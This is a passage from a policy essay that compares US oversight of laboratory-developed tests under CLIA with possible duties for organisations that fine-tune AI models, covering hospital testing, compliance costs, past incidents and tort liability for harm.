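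None of this amounts to a test before first use, so Article 26 requires less of a hospital using an unmodified AI system than CLIA requires of a laboratory using an unmodified kit. The Act leaves nearly all the testing to the provider, which works well if the provider tested the system on patients like the hospital's. A hospital that modifies a system enough to become its provider takes on that testing, which is something like a duty to establish performance. The Act imposes hardly any duty to verify the performance of an unmodified system.

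The reform of device law could also change which of these duties apply to medical AI. According to Medical Device Network, one specialist, Gilbert, considers it uncertain how, when or even whether all the AI Act's requirements will be included in the device rules. He singled out human oversight as something Europe should not leave unresolved.

Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, required more of deployers than Article 26 does. A company using a high-risk system had to assess its impact every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the risk of algorithmic discrimination and the steps taken to reduce it. Ninety days is a long time for a hospital to use an altered model before assessing it, given that a laboratory that modifies a test has to validate it before reporting the first patient's result.

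Some American health laws might impose duties on an organisation that modifies a model. Under a 2024 federal rule against discrimination, health providers that take federal money had until May 2025 to begin making reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Since January 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their care, unless a licensed professional read it first. The network would be exempt because its clinicians read every draft. Neither rule would have required the network to repeat the developer's safety tests.

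### How hospitals check AI now

Local testing matters even for software that nobody has modified. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on their own hospital's patients. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and performed much worse than its developer had reported. Each hospital could have found this with a simple verification before its doctors relied on the program.

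Many hospitals still do not check the models they use. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 61 per cent of American hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent had tested them for bias. The survey dates from 2023 and mostly concerns older kinds of software, which produce a score that a hospital can compare with what happened to the patient. Checking free-text advice takes more work. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that encourages hospitals to monitor their AI tools after adopting them.

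Federal officials are considering whether CLIA itself should cover AI in more detail. In July 2026 CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for comments on updating the regulations. Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026) lists their questions, including what modifications laboratories commonly make to authorised tests, what difficulties they have establishing performance, and how they check AI tools that interpret results. The agencies have not proposed a rule, but the law firm thinks one might follow in one to three years.

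The agencies also asked about "data-only" facilities, which analyse results or images but never handle a specimen. The law firm describes a general consensus that such facilities do not need a CLIA certificate. The hospital network's model is in much the same position, because it reads notes and laboratory results but examines no samples. Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS RFI* (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the Enhancing CLIA Act, that would extend CLIA to some digital laboratory data and outside software. The bill would also create a public database of laboratory-developed tests and require laboratories to report serious errors. Similar records for modified models would let a hospital see whether another hospital had already found a fault.

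The professional societies that replied mostly want the laboratory, not the software's vendor, to remain responsible for checking the software. ADLM (2026), an association for laboratory medicine, recommended that AI tools meet the same standards of validation and monitoring as traditional tests. AMP (2026), the Association for Molecular Pathology, asked CMS to require laboratories to show that the results of tests they develop accurately reflect the patient's condition, which the current rule does not require. AMP had sued to stop the FDA from regulating these tests, so its request suggests that laboratories object less to the duty than to the FDA enforcing it.

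The College of American Pathologists argues in *CLIA’s future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026) that laboratories cannot adequately validate or monitor an AI system if its maker withholds essential information as proprietary.

### Dividing the tests for the hospital network

Under the laboratory rule, the hospital network would have had to establish its model's performance as soon as it fine-tuned the weights. It could not have relied on the developer's figures for medical warnings or refusals, because fine-tuning might have changed both, but it would not have had to repeat all of the developer's tests.

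| What the network needs to know | Who can find out |
|---|---|
| What the developer filtered out of the original training data | The developer |
| Whether the original could help with biological weapons even after hostile fine-tuning | The developer, before release |
| Whether drafts warn about doses for patients with failing kidneys | The network |
| Whether the model still refuses to explain how to poison a patient | The network, with its own questions and the developer's |
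| Whether the drug database or other tools create new dangers | The network |
| Whether the altered model is more useful for cyberattacks | The network, with the developer or an outside specialist |
| Whether the original training data contained the test questions | The developer |

The network can rely on facts about the past, such as what data the developer removed, and to some extent on tests in which the developer tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. If months of deliberate training on biology did not make the original model unacceptably dangerous, 200 million tokens of discharge letters are unlikely to do so. That reasoning doesn't extend to medical advice, where the letters may do more damage than anything the developer tried, or to tools the developer did not test.

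Tests for cyberattacks and weapons are the hardest to arrange. The developer will not want to publish its questions, and the network should not send its altered weights to the developer, because a model can sometimes reproduce text from its training data, which here includes patients' records. The developer could supply a program that runs on the network's servers and reports only the scores, but a determined customer could extract the questions. An outside evaluator working inside the hospital, under the same duty of confidentiality as its staff, would avoid both problems but cost more. A small hospital would probably need to share an evaluator with others that had modified the same model.

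If the developer refuses to help, the network is still responsible for the missing information about the model's safety. A laboratory that cannot establish an important characteristic of a test should not report the results. Similarly, a hospital that cannot find out whether its model is safe enough should choose another model or narrow its use, for instance by letting it summarise notes but not suggest doses. If enough hospitals did this, developers might be persuaded to share more.

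The network also has to decide when to repeat the work. In *Christine Bump and Shannon Bennet on AI meets LDT*, Bennett warns laboratories about enthusiastic developers who keep adjusting their software, and recommends grouping changes into numbered releases and testing changes to the algorithm more thoroughly than cosmetic ones. The network would rerun all its tests when the model's weights changed, and only those involving doses when it installed a new drug database. A named clinician or scientist would sign for each release before anyone used it, so that an investigator could see from the record what the network knew when it let the model advise on patients.

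## Finding the risks that no one has been assigned

A laboratory can meet every duty in the CLIA regulations and still run a test whose result has no bearing on the patient's illness. Around 2010, some laboratories tested people with chronic fatigue syndrome for a virus called XMRV because early research, misled by a contaminant, had mistakenly linked the two. The laboratories had apparently all detected XMRV accurately, according to the Association for Molecular Pathology's *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015).

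These tests had analytical validity, meaning they accurately measured what they set out to measure, but they lacked clinical validity, because finding the virus did not show that a patient had the syndrome. CMS does not assess the clinical validity of any test under CLIA, as the U.S. Department of Justice pointed out when it defended the FDA's 2024 rule. A test can lack clinical validity even if its marker is related to the disease. In the department's example, a blood test for Alzheimer's disease would be useless if the laboratory set the cut-off for a positive result in the wrong place.

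The FDA would have reviewed clinical validity under its rule, but the court held that the agency had no power over LDTs. Papagiannopoulos concludes that clinical validity is now unregulated at the federal level for most LDTs. A patient can get the wrong treatment even if the laboratory's director approves a sound procedure, the inspector finds the records in order, and the doctor reads the result correctly. New York's reviewers catch some bad tests, and insurers can refuse to pay for others, but patients outside New York can still receive them.

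### Twenty cases and the laboratories' answer

In November 2015, the FDA published case studies of 20 LDTs that it said had harmed or might have harmed patients. Three concerned ovarian cancer. In a 2017 discussion paper, the FDA wrote that women without symptoms had undergone unnecessary major surgery before anyone showed that such screening tests did not work.

The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) replied within four weeks that FDA oversight might have prevented harm from "only a few" of the 20. Some of its corrections seriously weakened the FDA's case. One of the ovarian tests was never sold in the United States, because other scientists had found faults in the published research. The FDA had also criticised prenatal blood tests that look for extra chromosomes. AMP cited a false-positive rate of 0.08 per cent for these tests, compared with 5 to 6 per cent for the FDA's suggested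 alternative when used to screen for Down's syndrome. The alternative also relied on a blood test that the FDA had not cleared for this purpose.

AMP's defence of Lyme disease testing was weaker. AMP divided eight known false positives by at least 50,000 tests and reported an error rate of 0.016 per cent. That would be the true rate only if someone had checked all the other positive results. In the same passage, AMP wrote that both LDTs and FDA-cleared tests for Lyme disease have high false-positive rates.

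In one case, laboratories altered approved tests for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, by running them on samples stored in a fluid called SurePath. The FDA warned that these tests might miss infections. AMP answered that the fluid's maker had found missed infections only in simulated samples stored for five weeks, longer than laboratories normally keep them. But it conceded that CLIA's inspectors, or the private bodies that stand in for them, had not made sure that laboratories validated the change. So someone can have a clear duty to check a modification and still not do it.

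AMP agreed that another of the ovarian tests, OvaSure, lacked validity, and it did not defend a fibromyalgia test or a genetic test for heart disease risk. It argued that "modernized" CLIA oversight, with outside experts, would have dealt with such tests. But that system was AMP's own proposal, and in September 2026 AMP was still asking CMS for a rule on clinical validity.

The FDA had more evidence by the time it issued its 2024 rule. According to the Justice Department's brief, the agency had found tests that measured something with "no clear relevance" to the disease, and others based on disproven science. Published studies had found that some LDTs gave inconsistent results. The agency had also seen serious problems in laboratories' applications. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it had let some laboratories notify it and then use their tests before it authorised them. According to the Congressional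 Research Service, the FDA said that some of these tests performed badly or had been poorly validated.

This evidence doesn't show how common bad tests are, because the FDA collected failures and the laboratories developing COVID-19 tests were working in an emergency. The Justice Department acknowledged that the evidence did not mean every laboratory was making bad tests.

### What the accuracy studies measured

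The laboratories' best evidence is *Comparison of Laboratory-Developed Tests and FDA-Approved Assays* (Kim, Bartley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 6,897 results that laboratories reported for proficiency-testing samples. The tests looked for mutations in three genes, BRAF, EGFR and KRAS, which help doctors choose cancer drugs. LDTs and FDA-approved tests were both highly accurate and performed about equally well. *Performance comparison of different analytic methods*, a companion analysis of the same results, found that LDTs made without a commercial kit were at least 96.8 per cent accurate for each gene. Of the 26 commercial kits, 23 were more than 95 per cent accurate.

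More than 60 per cent of the laboratories using the FDA-approved tests had modified the tests' intended use, according to G2 Intelligence's *LDTs, FDA-Approved Companion Diagnostics Perform Similarly* (2018). Those modified tests were therefore LDTs too. Kim and colleagues took the results as support for both kinds of test. The results also suggest that many laboratories can modify a kit without making it inaccurate. But if a laboratory had changed a kit to test a different kind of tumour or specimen, a standard sample from the programme might not have revealed a fault.

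The organisers had also characterised the contents of the study's samples well, and the laboratories knew they were being checked. All the authors were committee members or staff of the College of American Pathologists, which ran the testing programme. In an interview, *Most Laboratory Testing For Cancer-Causing Gene Mutations Found Reliable*, they reported no conflicts of interest.

The study's main limitation is that it measured only analytical validity, meaning whether the tests accurately detect what they are designed to detect. Doctors already knew that these three genes mattered for treatment, so the results cannot show whether a new ovarian cancer test, for example, identifies women with cancer. The FDA's most worrying examples were tests of that kind.

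Small differences in accuracy can also matter when many patients take a test. *The Clinical and Economic Impact of Inaccurate EGFR Mutation Tests* compares an FDA-approved test with LDTs from a lung cancer trial. The LDTs correctly identified 96.8 per cent of patients with the mutation and 97.8 per cent of those without it, compared with 98.1 and 99.3 per cent for the approved test. If 1,000 patients got valid results and 150 of them had the mutation, the LDTs would miss about five mutations and wrongly report about 19, while the approved test would miss about three and wrongly report about six. The LDTs also failed to give a valid result more often, in 15.6 per cent of tests compared with 8.9 per cent. There was little published evidence on other EGFR tests, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

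The evidence suggests that good laboratories measure well-understood markers accurately, but that some laboratories have sold tests with little or no clinical meaning. CLIA is therefore strongest on measurement accuracy, where the laboratories' record is already good.

### What might change under CLIA

If AMP is right, CMS could narrow the gap in clinical validity without a new statute. In its reply to the agency's 2026 request for comments, AMP argued for a rule on the grounds that the CLIA statute already calls for "valid and reliable" examinations.

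AMP's proposed standard looks easy to meet. It lists 13 kinds of acceptable evidence, from clinical trials to published literature and "case studies or histories", and apparently any one of them is enough. A laboratory might support a risky cancer test with a few case histories. CMS could prevent this by asking for stronger evidence when a wrong result could lead to surgery or deprive a patient of an effective drug.

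The legal position is also less secure than AMP suggests. CMS has long taken "valid" in the statute to mean analytically valid. If it changed its interpretation, someone could object, as the laboratories did to the FDA, that the agency was claiming a new power under an old law. AMP probably wouldn't sue over a rule it had requested, but a laboratory might.

Congress could remove the doubt by passing H.R. 8890, the Enhancing CLIA Act, which would require LDTs to have a reasonable assurance of both analytical and clinical validity. The National Law Review notes that the bill overlaps with CMS's questions about how laboratories validate tests that the FDA has not reviewed. Officials at both CMS and the FDA have said that CMS lacks the expertise to judge whether tests work, so the bill would also have to provide money and specialists.

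CMS might instead weaken its rules. In *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, Sundling (2026), a pathologist, warned in September that a professional society expected a proposal to do so. Sundling wanted CMS to close gaps in LDT oversight and regulate AI in laboratories thoroughly.

By October CMS had proposed that doctoral scientists who direct laboratories running complex tests should no longer need board certification, a professional qualification in their field. ADLM (2026) strongly opposes the change, and AMP had listed board certification among the reasons the present system works. If no federal agency reviews clinical validity, patients depend heavily on the director's judgement, so this seems a poor time to lower the qualifications for the job.

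### Where the AI gaps are

Modified AI models can fall into a similar gap. The hospital network and the original developer could both comply with Europe's rules for general-purpose models even if fine-tuning removed the warning about kidney failure. Device law may cover the network's software, but both sets of rules could fail to cover the same loss of safety in a model that gives staff informal advice.

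A chain of modifiers makes this worse, even if each one tests carefully. Suppose an original model fails on 1 per cent of safety prompts. Three organisations fine-tune it in turn, and the failure rate rises to 2, then 3, then 4 per cent. Each organisation compares its model only with the one it received, using 770 prompts per version and accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the three tests are independent, the chance that none detects a rise is about 40 per cent. Comparing the last model with the original would detect the difference about 97 per cent of the time.

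A rule should therefore require each modifier to compare its model with the original as well as with the version it received. That is possible only if every modifier passes on the model's history. If one removes the original's name from the documentation, the next may not know which model to compare against.

Someone who uploads open weights anonymously may be impossible to find. The site hosting the file can remove it, but most proposals give duties to developers, modifiers and deployers, not to hosts. European law already requires online platforms to deal with reports of illegal content, but a model without refusals is not usually illegal in itself. A rule could require large hosting sites to keep a contact for each uploader, link modified models to their originals and respond to credible reports of danger, though it could not recover copies that people had already downloaded.

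In other cases the law gives a duty to someone who lacks the evidence to meet it, such as a hospital that does not know what was in the original training data, or a developer that never sees the modified versions of its model. Even good test results may not show that a model is safe to use, because it can match specialists' advice on past cases while clinicians who use it make more mistakes. Only the hospital can find that out, by tracking its patients' outcomes. Benchmark scores cannot replace this evidence, which is the closest AI equivalent to clinical validity.

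### How many incidents have come to light

Few publicly documented incidents involve serious harm from a fine-tuned language model. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained GPT-J, an open-weight model, on posts from an abusive internet forum, then let it post there thousands of times. He also published the modified model's weights on Hugging Face, which later blocked downloads. In 2023 criminals advertised a tool called WormGPT, reportedly also built on GPT-J, but there is little public evidence of what its buyers achieved.

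The clearest harm involves image models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders were fine-tuning open-weight image models on pictures of real victims of child sexual abuse to create new abuse images. These were not frontier language models, but the case shows that people will modify open models to commit serious crimes.

The small number of other cases is a reason not to exaggerate the danger, but it is weak evidence of safety because almost nobody has to record modifications or report their effects. The FDA had a similar problem with LDTs because laboratories did not have to report harmful events to it.

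### Do existing laws already cover modifiers?

Some people would rather improve the laws for each sector than create a general regime for AI. Sheldon Campbell, a laboratory director and Yale professor, argued similarly about LDTs, telling Healthcare Dive that gradual changes within CLIA made more sense than a second regulatory system. The case for applying this argument to AI is fairly strong. An employer that unlawfully rejects job applicants because of their race is responsible whether a manager or a fine-tuned model made the decision. Hospitals already owe their patients a duty of care, and bank supervisors examine how banks manage risk. These laws apply no matter how little compute the modifier used.

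However, whether a sector law applies depends on what someone does with a model. A person who removes a model's refusals and posts the weights online may not work in any regulated sector. A software firm that fine-tunes a model to find security flaws has no equivalent of a CLIA inspector, although the model could help attackers. And laboratories were already under a detailed sector law when the gap in clinical validity appeared. Legislators should therefore check what an existing regulator examines before assuming it covers a new danger.

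This is also the main limit of the LDT precedent. When Judge Jordan struck down the FDA's rule, laboratories returned to a system with certificates, inspections, outside tests and directors who are responsible for the results. If a court struck down a rule on AI modifiers, most modifiers would return only to general laws, such as those on negligence and fraud, few of which require anyone to test a modified model before using it. A legislature should therefore put a few basic duties in the statute itself, such as testing a modified model and keeping the results, so that those duties survive if a court strikes down an agency's more detailed rules.

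### A check for missing duties

Anyone writing a rule can look for gaps by listing specific hazards and naming who can detect, prevent and repair each one. "Unsafe advice" is too vague to assign, but "the draft omits a warning about kidney failure" is specific enough. They should name particular organisations or roles, not "industry" or "the supply chain", and then find the legal provision that requires someone to act.

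| Hazard | Who can detect it | Who can prevent it | Who can repair it | Who has to act now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's test measures something unrelated to the disease | The laboratory, or researchers who follow patients | The laboratory | The laboratory, by withdrawing the test | Nobody under federal testing rules, for most LDTs |
| Fine-tuning removes a dose warning | The hospital | The hospital, by testing before use | The hospital | The hospital, if its software is a medical device |
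| Small losses of safety add up over several modifications | The latest modifier, if it has the original | Each modifier | The latest modifier, for its own copy | Usually nobody |
| Someone fine-tunes open weights to help with cyberattacks | The developer before release; the hosting site sometimes | The developer, by filtering data or withholding the weights | Nobody, once copies have spread | The developer, under Europe's systemic-risk rules |
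| An anonymous user posts a model without refusals | The hosting site, or anyone who tests the model | The developer, in part | The hosting site, for its own copy | Usually nobody |

If someone can deal with a hazard but has no duty to do so, the drafter can add that duty to the rule. If the responsible organisation lacks evidence, the drafter should specify who must supply it and when. For the dose warning, the rule could require the developer to give the hospital its test questions before fine-tuning begins. The drafter should also ask who would notice if a duty were neglected, since some laboratories did not validate their altered HPV tests even though CLIA required it.

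## Weighing the cost to innovation

Meeting any duty that closes a gap takes time and money, and some organisations will respond by not making a useful test or model. The FDA had to estimate the cost of its 2024 rule before issuing it. In the accompanying economic analysis, *Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*, the agency estimated a total of between $12.57 billion and $78.99 billion over twenty years, with a main estimate of $28.61 billion.

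The range is so wide mainly because nobody knew how many laboratories made their own tests. About one in ten of New York's qualified laboratories did, so the FDA assumed the same share nationwide. That gave 1,181 laboratories with 79,114 tests. The agency halved both numbers for its low estimate and doubled them for its high estimate.

The main estimate is about $24 million per laboratory over twenty years, or $1.2 million a year. The low and high totals, each divided by its own number of laboratories, give $21 million and $33 million. An average per test is less useful. Dividing the main estimate by the number of existing tests gives about $360,000 each, but the rule exempted most of those tests from its most expensive duties. Including the 10,013 new or modified tests that the FDA expected each year lowers the average to about $100,000.

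Few tests would have cost close to either average. The FDA expected about 90 per cent of laboratories' costs to come from premarket review, which would have affected about 3 per cent of tests. Preparing an application for a moderate-risk test would have cost about $247,000 if the laboratory could compare the test with an existing one, and about $499,000 if the test needed a clinical study. Based on the FDA's totals, a high-risk application would have cost about $4.4 million.

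### What the FDA expected patients to gain

The FDA put the benefits at $3.51 billion a year and the costs at $1.29 billion, including its own, after discounting future amounts by 7 per cent a year. Most of the benefit would have come from fewer wrong diagnoses. The agency estimated that faulty tests caused about 53,000 preventable harms a year in cancer, heart disease and infections.

These figures are unstable. Seven months earlier, the FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests Regulatory Impact Analysis (Proposed Rule)* (2023) gave main estimates of $31.41 billion in benefits and $5.87 billion in costs. The benefits estimate then fell by almost nine-tenths, partly because the agency had first assumed that half of all patients tested received an LDT. It cut this share to 10 per cent, a figure chosen by "professional judgement", after learning that LDTs made up 3.9 per cent of orders at one academic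 hospital system. Such a large change in seven months makes the estimate a poor guide to the true benefit, although the main estimate of benefits exceeded that of costs both times.

After losing in court, the FDA kept its estimates of the rule's costs and benefits. *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) reports that ending the rule saves $1.44 billion a year and forgoes benefits of $3.72 billion, both in 2024 dollars. It adds that the ranges for the two estimates overlap, so the rule's costs might have exceeded its benefits, and that the FDA never estimated the effect on innovation.

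The laboratories that sued thought the FDA had understated costs by several orders of magnitude, according to FDA Law Blog's *Ten Words We Won’t Miss* (2025), but that can't be literally true. Even a hundredfold increase would mean $129 billion a year, and the whole medical laboratory industry took in about $36 billion in 2017. Laboratories would have dropped tests long before spending that much.

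The more serious objection is that laboratories would withdraw tests. The LDT Coalition (2023), which represented laboratories, complained that the FDA had ignored whole categories of cost as well as the benefits of LDTs. The FDA admitted that it could not estimate how many tests laboratories would withdraw. Withdrawing a test could do great harm to a patient who needed it, even if it costs the laboratory very little.

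### What laboratories said patients would lose

The laboratories' argument is strongest for rare diseases, because so few patients share the cost of an application. Over ten years, a $247,000 application adds $247 to the cost of each result if a laboratory runs the test 100 times a year, but only about $5 if it runs the test 5,000 times a year.

Laboratories also said they had to change tests quickly when doctors adopted new treatments or diagnostic criteria. One commenter pointed out that predetermined change control plans would not help a laboratory that altered another company's kit, because the laboratory would first have to take its own version through premarket review.

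Small hospitals might have stopped offering some tests and sent samples elsewhere, which takes longer. One laboratory told the FDA that doing so would cost it $760,000 a year. Children's hospitals said they were especially exposed because they rely heavily on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The FDA exempted some tests for unmet needs, but Citeline's *It's Official* reports that the agency gave academic medical centres no general exemption. In a survey of academic pathology departments, 36 of 39 respondents expected the rule to reduce innovation, though it would also have cost their own departments money.

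The FDA's analysis cannot show whether small laboratories would have suffered most, because it assumed that costs rose in proportion to revenue. The agency therefore estimated the same average cost, 5.8 per cent of revenue, for laboratories of every size. A small laboratory with many rarely used tests could have paid far more. The agency did concede that the cost might be prohibitive for some laboratories, and that small ones would be less likely to innovate.

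### The first months of COVID-19

Both sides cite the early months of 2020. FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19* (2020) explains that laboratories outside the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could not offer a COVID-19 test until the FDA authorised it or adopted a policy that allowed it.

The FDA authorised the CDC's test in early February. Within days, public health laboratories found that some of its chemicals failed the checks they had to run before using it. The FDA did not tell them to leave out the faulty chemicals until the end of the month, and for weeks they had no authorised alternative, according to Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies*. The FDA was slow to notice how little testing was happening because it was in direct contact only with the tests' developers. On 29 February it began letting qualified laboratories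 use tests they had validated themselves while it reviewed those tests.

Critics of the FDA conclude that its review kept other laboratories' tests from patients when they were most needed. The FDA drew a different lesson from laboratories' first 125 requests for emergency authorisation of tests that detect the virus's genetic material. It found problems with the design or validation of 82 of the tests. These tests used fairly well-understood methods, and the laboratories had presented them as properly validated.

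The critics seem right about February. The FDA had authorised the faulty test, and the laboratories' own checks exposed the fault. But the 82 problem tests are a good reason not to rely on those checks alone. That count doesn't show how many patients received wrong results, since a poorly validated test may still be accurate. Conditions were also unusual. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) found that the FDA accepted weaker evidence partly because developers struggled to obtain patient samples.

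In an emergency, the best policy is probably to let a competent laboratory start testing after its own checks, require it to notify the regulator, and review the evidence soon afterwards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA define its policy on enforcement discretion before the next emergency, according to MedTech Dive. AI regulators could use the same approach for urgent repairs. A hospital that retrains a model to stop it recommending dangerous doses should not have to wait for permission while the old version stays in use.

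### The kit makers' complaint

A company that sells a test kit has to pay for studies and an FDA application. Once it has proved there is a market, laboratories can develop a similar test and sell the results without applying to the FDA. The FDA argued that this discouraged manufacturers from inventing tests, and that holding both to the same rules would encourage innovation. This is plausible, but the agency didn't estimate how many tests manufacturers had decided not to make.

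It had better evidence that the exemption was valuable. Some software developers were offering products for high-risk uses through partnerships with laboratories, and some contract manufacturers described themselves as consultants who only designed tests for laboratories to run. Companies had little reason to make these arrangements unless the exemption was valuable to them.

However, Papagiannopoulos notes that manufacturers have built some of the laboratories' discoveries into authorised kits. Rules that made it too expensive for laboratories to experiment could therefore leave manufacturers with fewer ideas to develop.

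Bad tests also have costs, including repeat testing and treatment for the wrong disease. The FDA found that doctors and patients often do not know which test a laboratory has used, so a laboratory may not lose business over a bad test or gain any by spending more on accuracy. Hospitals that buy fine-tuned models could also find it hard to judge quality, since two versions may write equally fluent advice even if only one has lost its safety warnings.

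### What testing might cost a modifier

The cost of rules for AI modifiers is harder still to estimate, because almost no modifiers have to register. Williams and colleagues collected counts of Microsoft's clients and of the models on Hugging Face, but these counts are dated, and one person may have uploaded dozens of the models.

Official estimates of compliance costs are also dated, and predate the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In 2021 the European Commission expected the Act's requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and a further €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that it complied. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at up to €330,000. A large manufacturer usually has such a system already, but a start-up may not.

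Testing alone would cost the hospital network in the worked example roughly $22,000, plus computing time. Suppose the network checks for missing dose warnings and lost refusals, using 770 prompts for each. If a clinician who costs $150 an hour spends five minutes writing each prompt, the 1,540 prompts cost about $19,000. The original and modified models then produce 3,080 answers, of which an AI grader flags about 60. Reading those and a random sample of 300 others, at three minutes each, costs about $2,700. The total is less than a tenth of the FDA's figure for its cheaper kind of moderate-risk application. If the 18,000 organisations that used Microsoft's service in late 2023 each ran these tests, they would spend about $400 million, compared with $4.5 billion for the same number of applications.

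So a duty to test and keep records costs far less than a duty to obtain permission. It could still be too much for a student or a two-person company, and it leaves out tests for cyberattacks and weapons, which need specialists. Williams and colleagues warn that if many more organisations had to make a formal case that their models were safe, there might not be enough experts to do the work well.

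### Who gains from each rule

In 2024 the main groups disagreed over California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers responsible for small modifications by others. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, organised a letter arguing that responsibility for misuse should fall on the people who misuse a model. Meta, which releases open-weight models, opposed the bill, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would damage open-source development. Among the large developers of closed models, OpenAI opposed the bill and preferred federal rules, while Anthropic concluded that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks. An affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, co-sponsored the bill.

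Start-ups have good reason to fear fixed costs, but exempting all modifiers would also help companies that can easily afford to test. When the court struck down the FDA's rule, Axios named the large testing companies Quest Diagnostics and Labcorp among the winners, along with academic medical centres. Besides people harmed by bad models, an AI exemption would hurt firms in the same position as the kit makers. A company that trained its own medical model and paid to test it would have to compete with one that fine-tuned another company's model without testing the result.

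If original developers responded to liability by forbidding modification, they would gain customers, since a hospital that wanted a medical model would have to buy one from them. Williams and colleagues think such restrictions could entrench developers' power. They also doubt that developers have the capacity or specialist knowledge to adapt their models to every field. Uses with few customers would be the most likely to suffer, much like tests for rare diseases. Safety research could suffer too, because some modifiers find faults in models and learn how to fix them.

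A ban would probably also push some customers of closed models towards open-weight ones, where no developer would see what they did. OpenAI's fine-tuning customers will have to decide whether to switch when the service stops accepting new jobs in January 2027.

### Cheaper ways to regulate

The FDA compared its final policy with three alternatives. It used similar assumptions for all four, so the differences between them are probably more reliable than the totals.

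| Policy | Cost a year | Benefit a year | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rule, phased in over four years | $1.29 billion | $3.51 billion | $2.22 billion |
| Phased in over three years | $1.39 billion | $3.57 billion | $2.18 billion |
| Phased in over six years, or ten for small laboratories | $1.09 billion | $3.10 billion | $2.01 billion |
| Original proposal, without the later exemptions | $5.83 billion | $4.21 billion | −$1.62 billion |

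The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2024), a consumer group, agreed that the final version struck the best balance. The final version improved on the original proposal mainly by exempting most existing tests. Together, the exemptions removed 78 per cent of the cost but only 17 per cent of the benefit. This supports exempting existing products when a regulator acts as late as the FDA did.

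A year or two to prepare is easier to justify than a long phase-in. Giving laboratories six to ten years would have saved about $200 million a year but lost about $410 million in benefits. AI models also change much faster than diagnostic tests, so a ten-year phase-in could outlast several generations of the models it was meant to cover.

Exempting small organisations looks efficient on the FDA's figures. About 92 per cent of the laboratories were small, but they offered only 22 per cent of the tests, so a rule that exempted them would still have covered most tests. The FDA chose instead to offer small laboratories lower fees. This would have helped only a little, because preparing a moderate-risk application cost more than ten times the full fee of $21,760. Size is a worse guide to risk in AI, where one person can post altered weights that thousands download. Small modifiers therefore need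 cheaper ways to comply more than they need an exemption.

An exemption for unmet needs protects patients with rare diseases, and the FDA expected it to cover about a fifth of new tests. But those patients may have no second test to check a result against. Perhaps a hospital that fine-tunes a model for a rare disease should be free to use it without prior approval, as long as it tests the model first.

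The LDT experience better supports sorting by risk. The FDA assumed that half of all LDTs would need no premarket review. It also planned to move most high-risk tests into the moderate category, which would have cut the expected number of high-risk applications from 287 a year to 115. An AI regulator could similarly reserve outside review for the riskiest uses and require only basic records for the rest.

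Regulators can also accept each other's work. The FDA expected New York's reviewers to handle about 12 per cent of the remaining applications, and accredited private reviewers to handle half of the remaining moderate-risk applications. It needed the help because it expected to spend about $155 million a year on reviews but collect about $69 million in fees. An AI regulator could similarly accept a medical regulator's review of the same model, as long as the review covered the exact version in use and the dangers the AI rules were meant to address.

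Shared tests may save modifiers the most work. During the pandemic, laboratories wanted to pool samples, testing several people's together to save time and materials. The FDA encouraged kit makers to get pooling authorised for their own kits, so that each laboratory would not have to validate the change and apply separately. A model's developer could similarly test a common kind of fine-tuning, so that each modifier would not have to.

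Hospitals could also share the cost of writing prompts. If fifty of them used the same 1,540 prompts, each would pay about $400 for its share of the writing and $2,700 for reading its own model's answers, a total of about $3,100 instead of $22,000. Each hospital would still need some prompts of its own, because a shared set could miss a fault that came from one hospital's records.

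## Deciding who pays after harm

Testing makes an injury less likely, but a hospital that tests carefully may still hurt a patient, who will want compensation. American courts would decide the claim mainly under state tort law, which judges developed in cases about machines, drugs and doctors. No court appears to have ruled on harm from a model altered by someone other than its original developer, so lawyers have to argue from those older cases.

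### What an injured patient has to prove

The simplest claim is negligence. The patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable organisation would, and so caused the injury. The patient can bring this claim against a hospital or a developer, whether or not a model counts as a product. A hospital that fine-tuned a model and never repeated the safety tests would struggle to defend itself, because researchers have published warnings about the danger since 2023. Even if few other hospitals run such tests, a court could still find it negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although the industry had no general custom of carrying them.

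A claim of defective design concerns the product more than anyone's conduct. In many states, the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For a fine-tuned model, the alternative might be an extra filter or training data with more examples of dose warnings. The patient would need an expert with access to the model to show that the alternative would have kept the warning without making the model much less useful.

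This claim also requires a product, and American courts have not settled whether software is one. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom guide whose readers had eaten poisonous mushrooms, because the claim concerned the ideas in the book. AI developers can make the same argument about a chatbot's words. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought by the mother of a boy who had killed himself, a federal judge let a product liability claim proceed because it concerned the design of the app. The parties later settled. As of December 2025, no court had decided liability in the chatbot cases (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025).

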